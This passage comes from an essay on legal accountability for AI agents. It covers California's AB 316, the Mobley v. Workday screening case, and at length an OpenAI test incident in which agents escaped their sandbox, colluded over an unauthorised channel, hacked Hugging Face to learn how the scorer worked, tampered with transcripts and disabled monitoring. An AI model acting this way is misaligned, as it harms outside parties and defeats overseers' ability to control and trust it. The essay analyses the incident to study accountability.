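Matthias worried about the second argument, and AB 316 lets defendants present evidence for it. If the landlord convinces the jury that nobody could have foreseen the agent's choice, the tenant may get nothing.

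Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation or other parties' fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, and the final text expressly protects both kinds of evidence.

Allowing arguments about other people's fault could also reduce what victims recover. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault, some of them shifted its share of the blame to the victim. California's negligence law already reduces a victim's claim to the extent that the victim's own carelessness caused the injury. A juror who wanted to blame the heating agent might instead decide that the tenant should have called someone sooner. We don't know whether real juries do this, but AB 316 doesn't specify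 who should bear the AI's share of the blame.

### A supplier as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), all of them rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

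Workday argued that it wasn't liable under the employment laws Mobley relied on because it wasn't an employer, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains. Mobley argued that the employers had made Workday their agent, and in 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue that claim. Akin Gump, another law firm, reports that the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court relied heavily on how much decision-making authority the software had.

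The "agent" in this argument is Workday, not its software, but the software's autonomy helps Mobley's case. The more the software decided without the employers, the more plausible it is that they had delegated the decision to Workday. A supplier's advertising about how little its customers need to do may therefore be evidence against it.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the court wanted, in part, to avoid loopholes in liability. Such a loophole could arise here if an employer blamed the software and the supplier pointed out that it employed none of the applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's theory.

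Mobley's claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice shuts out one group more than others, whatever anyone intended. As with the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour, the court doesn't have to decide what a program was meant to do. But Mobley still has to prove a pattern in decisions that other people's computers made.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. The company has kept trying to narrow the case. In January 2026, HR Dive reported, it argued that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and cited two federal appeals courts that agree. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing) summed up the effect of a March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports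 that by early July Judge Rita Lin had largely refused another request to dismiss amended claims. The law firm Duane Morris describes the latest ruling as mostly procedural.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether Workday is liable. More than three years after he sued, Mobley had established only that he could pursue those questions in court. He still had more recourse than the rejected candidate in Loi and Spielkamp's example, who may have had no right to question the software's developer. Each side can now demand evidence from the other, so Mobley may learn how the screening worked even if he loses.

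### Who made the decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

A much larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a flawed program to exploit and requires a piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and got out of their isolated test environment. On 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

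OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human chose the target, but people at OpenAI had set the task, chosen the models and run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI says it didn't apply its usual monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

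OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it shouldn't have had. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed after repairs. This looks more like Thompson's problem of many hands than a responsibility gap, because one team had seen the warning signs and other people decided whether to continue.

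These facts make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected trouble. They don't show that anyone should have expected this particular break-in, but failing to foresee the exact harm wouldn't have excused Thompson's executive either.

### How long each element took

The elements of accountability, in Bovens's sense, arrived at very different times.

| Element | Date | Who supplied it | Days after 11 July |
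|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 21 July | OpenAI | 10 |
| Questions from outside investigators | From 29 July | METR and Redwood Research, by agreement with OpenAI | 18 |
| Detailed explanation | 26 August | OpenAI, with a separate report on the agents by METR | 46 |
| Formal requests under the EU's AI Act | October | European Commission's AI Office | 82 to 95 |
| Lawsuit | 16 November | California's attorney general | 128 |
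| Judgement by a court or regulator | None by 6 December | | |
| Penalty or court order | None by 6 December | | |

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. For those four days, OpenAI, despite its large security team, was in a similar position to the unidentified owner of the OpenClaw agent. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a first account. It promised a technical report and said that its Safety and Security Committee, a board-level or similar oversight body, was following the review.

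Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### An independent inquiry into the agents

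The main outside investigators were two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded instead that their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. METR also found that many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. The attack is a strong example of the problem that O'Keefe and colleagues want to address by having agents refuse unlawful work.

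The investigators could read the written reasoning of individual agents in about 1,300 transcripts, which is evidence that no inquiry into human conduct would have. But agents had tampered, on a small scale, with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The three investigators also had far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

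METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period that the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

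A more serious limitation is that the inquiry's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents during training. METR could explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but its job wasn't to establish why managers had left the tests unmonitored or who had missed the warning in May. On those points the public has OpenAI's own account, which refers to "an internal team" and to unnamed leaders. There was therefore little independent scrutiny of the people who could be held accountable for the agents' conduct.

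The Decoder reported that METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. This would be an improvement, but investigators who need a company's permission can't compel it to answer questions.

### California's accusation and OpenAI's answer

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about its safety. He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the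 risky ones.

In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta counts the break-in among "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The claim about foreseeability matters because, if AB 316 applies to this suit, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously, but it could still try to show that nobody could have expected what they did.

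In its public response to the suit, OpenAI didn't blame the agents. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The objection to being singled out may be fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. But it could backfire as a legal defence, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have prepared for it.

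Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had managed to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also says that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, which could be true despite these disclosures. Other companies that see such disclosures used as evidence may decide to publish less. A legal duty to report would reduce that temptation, since a company couldn't then avoid a lawsuit just by keeping quiet.

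By late August, without a court order, OpenAI had taken the main model involved out of use, tightened its monitoring and put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. These measures may do more for safety than a fine would. In Bovens's terms they are control, and OpenAI can relax them when it chooses. If a court had ordered them, OpenAI would have to justify any departure to a judge.

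### What the European Commission can ask

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties with powers that METR lacked. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information and fine providers whose answers are incomplete or misleading. If the information isn't enough, the office can evaluate a model directly, appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code.

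The AI Office could use these powers only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation.

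Constantin (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The right to make such requests matters because a company that volunteers information decides what is relevant, while a formal request exposes it to penalties for leaving something out.

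Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

It isn't clear whether the AI Act applies to the incidents discussed in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), in which models escaped from a test environment. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

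The lawyers' reading would leave a large gap in the Act. Developers switch off safeguards during tests to learn the worst a model can do, so some of the most dangerous agents may never reach customers. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that drove the attack. A research exemption makes sense when an experiment can harm only the laboratory that runs it, but this one affected Hugging Face, which had no part in running it.
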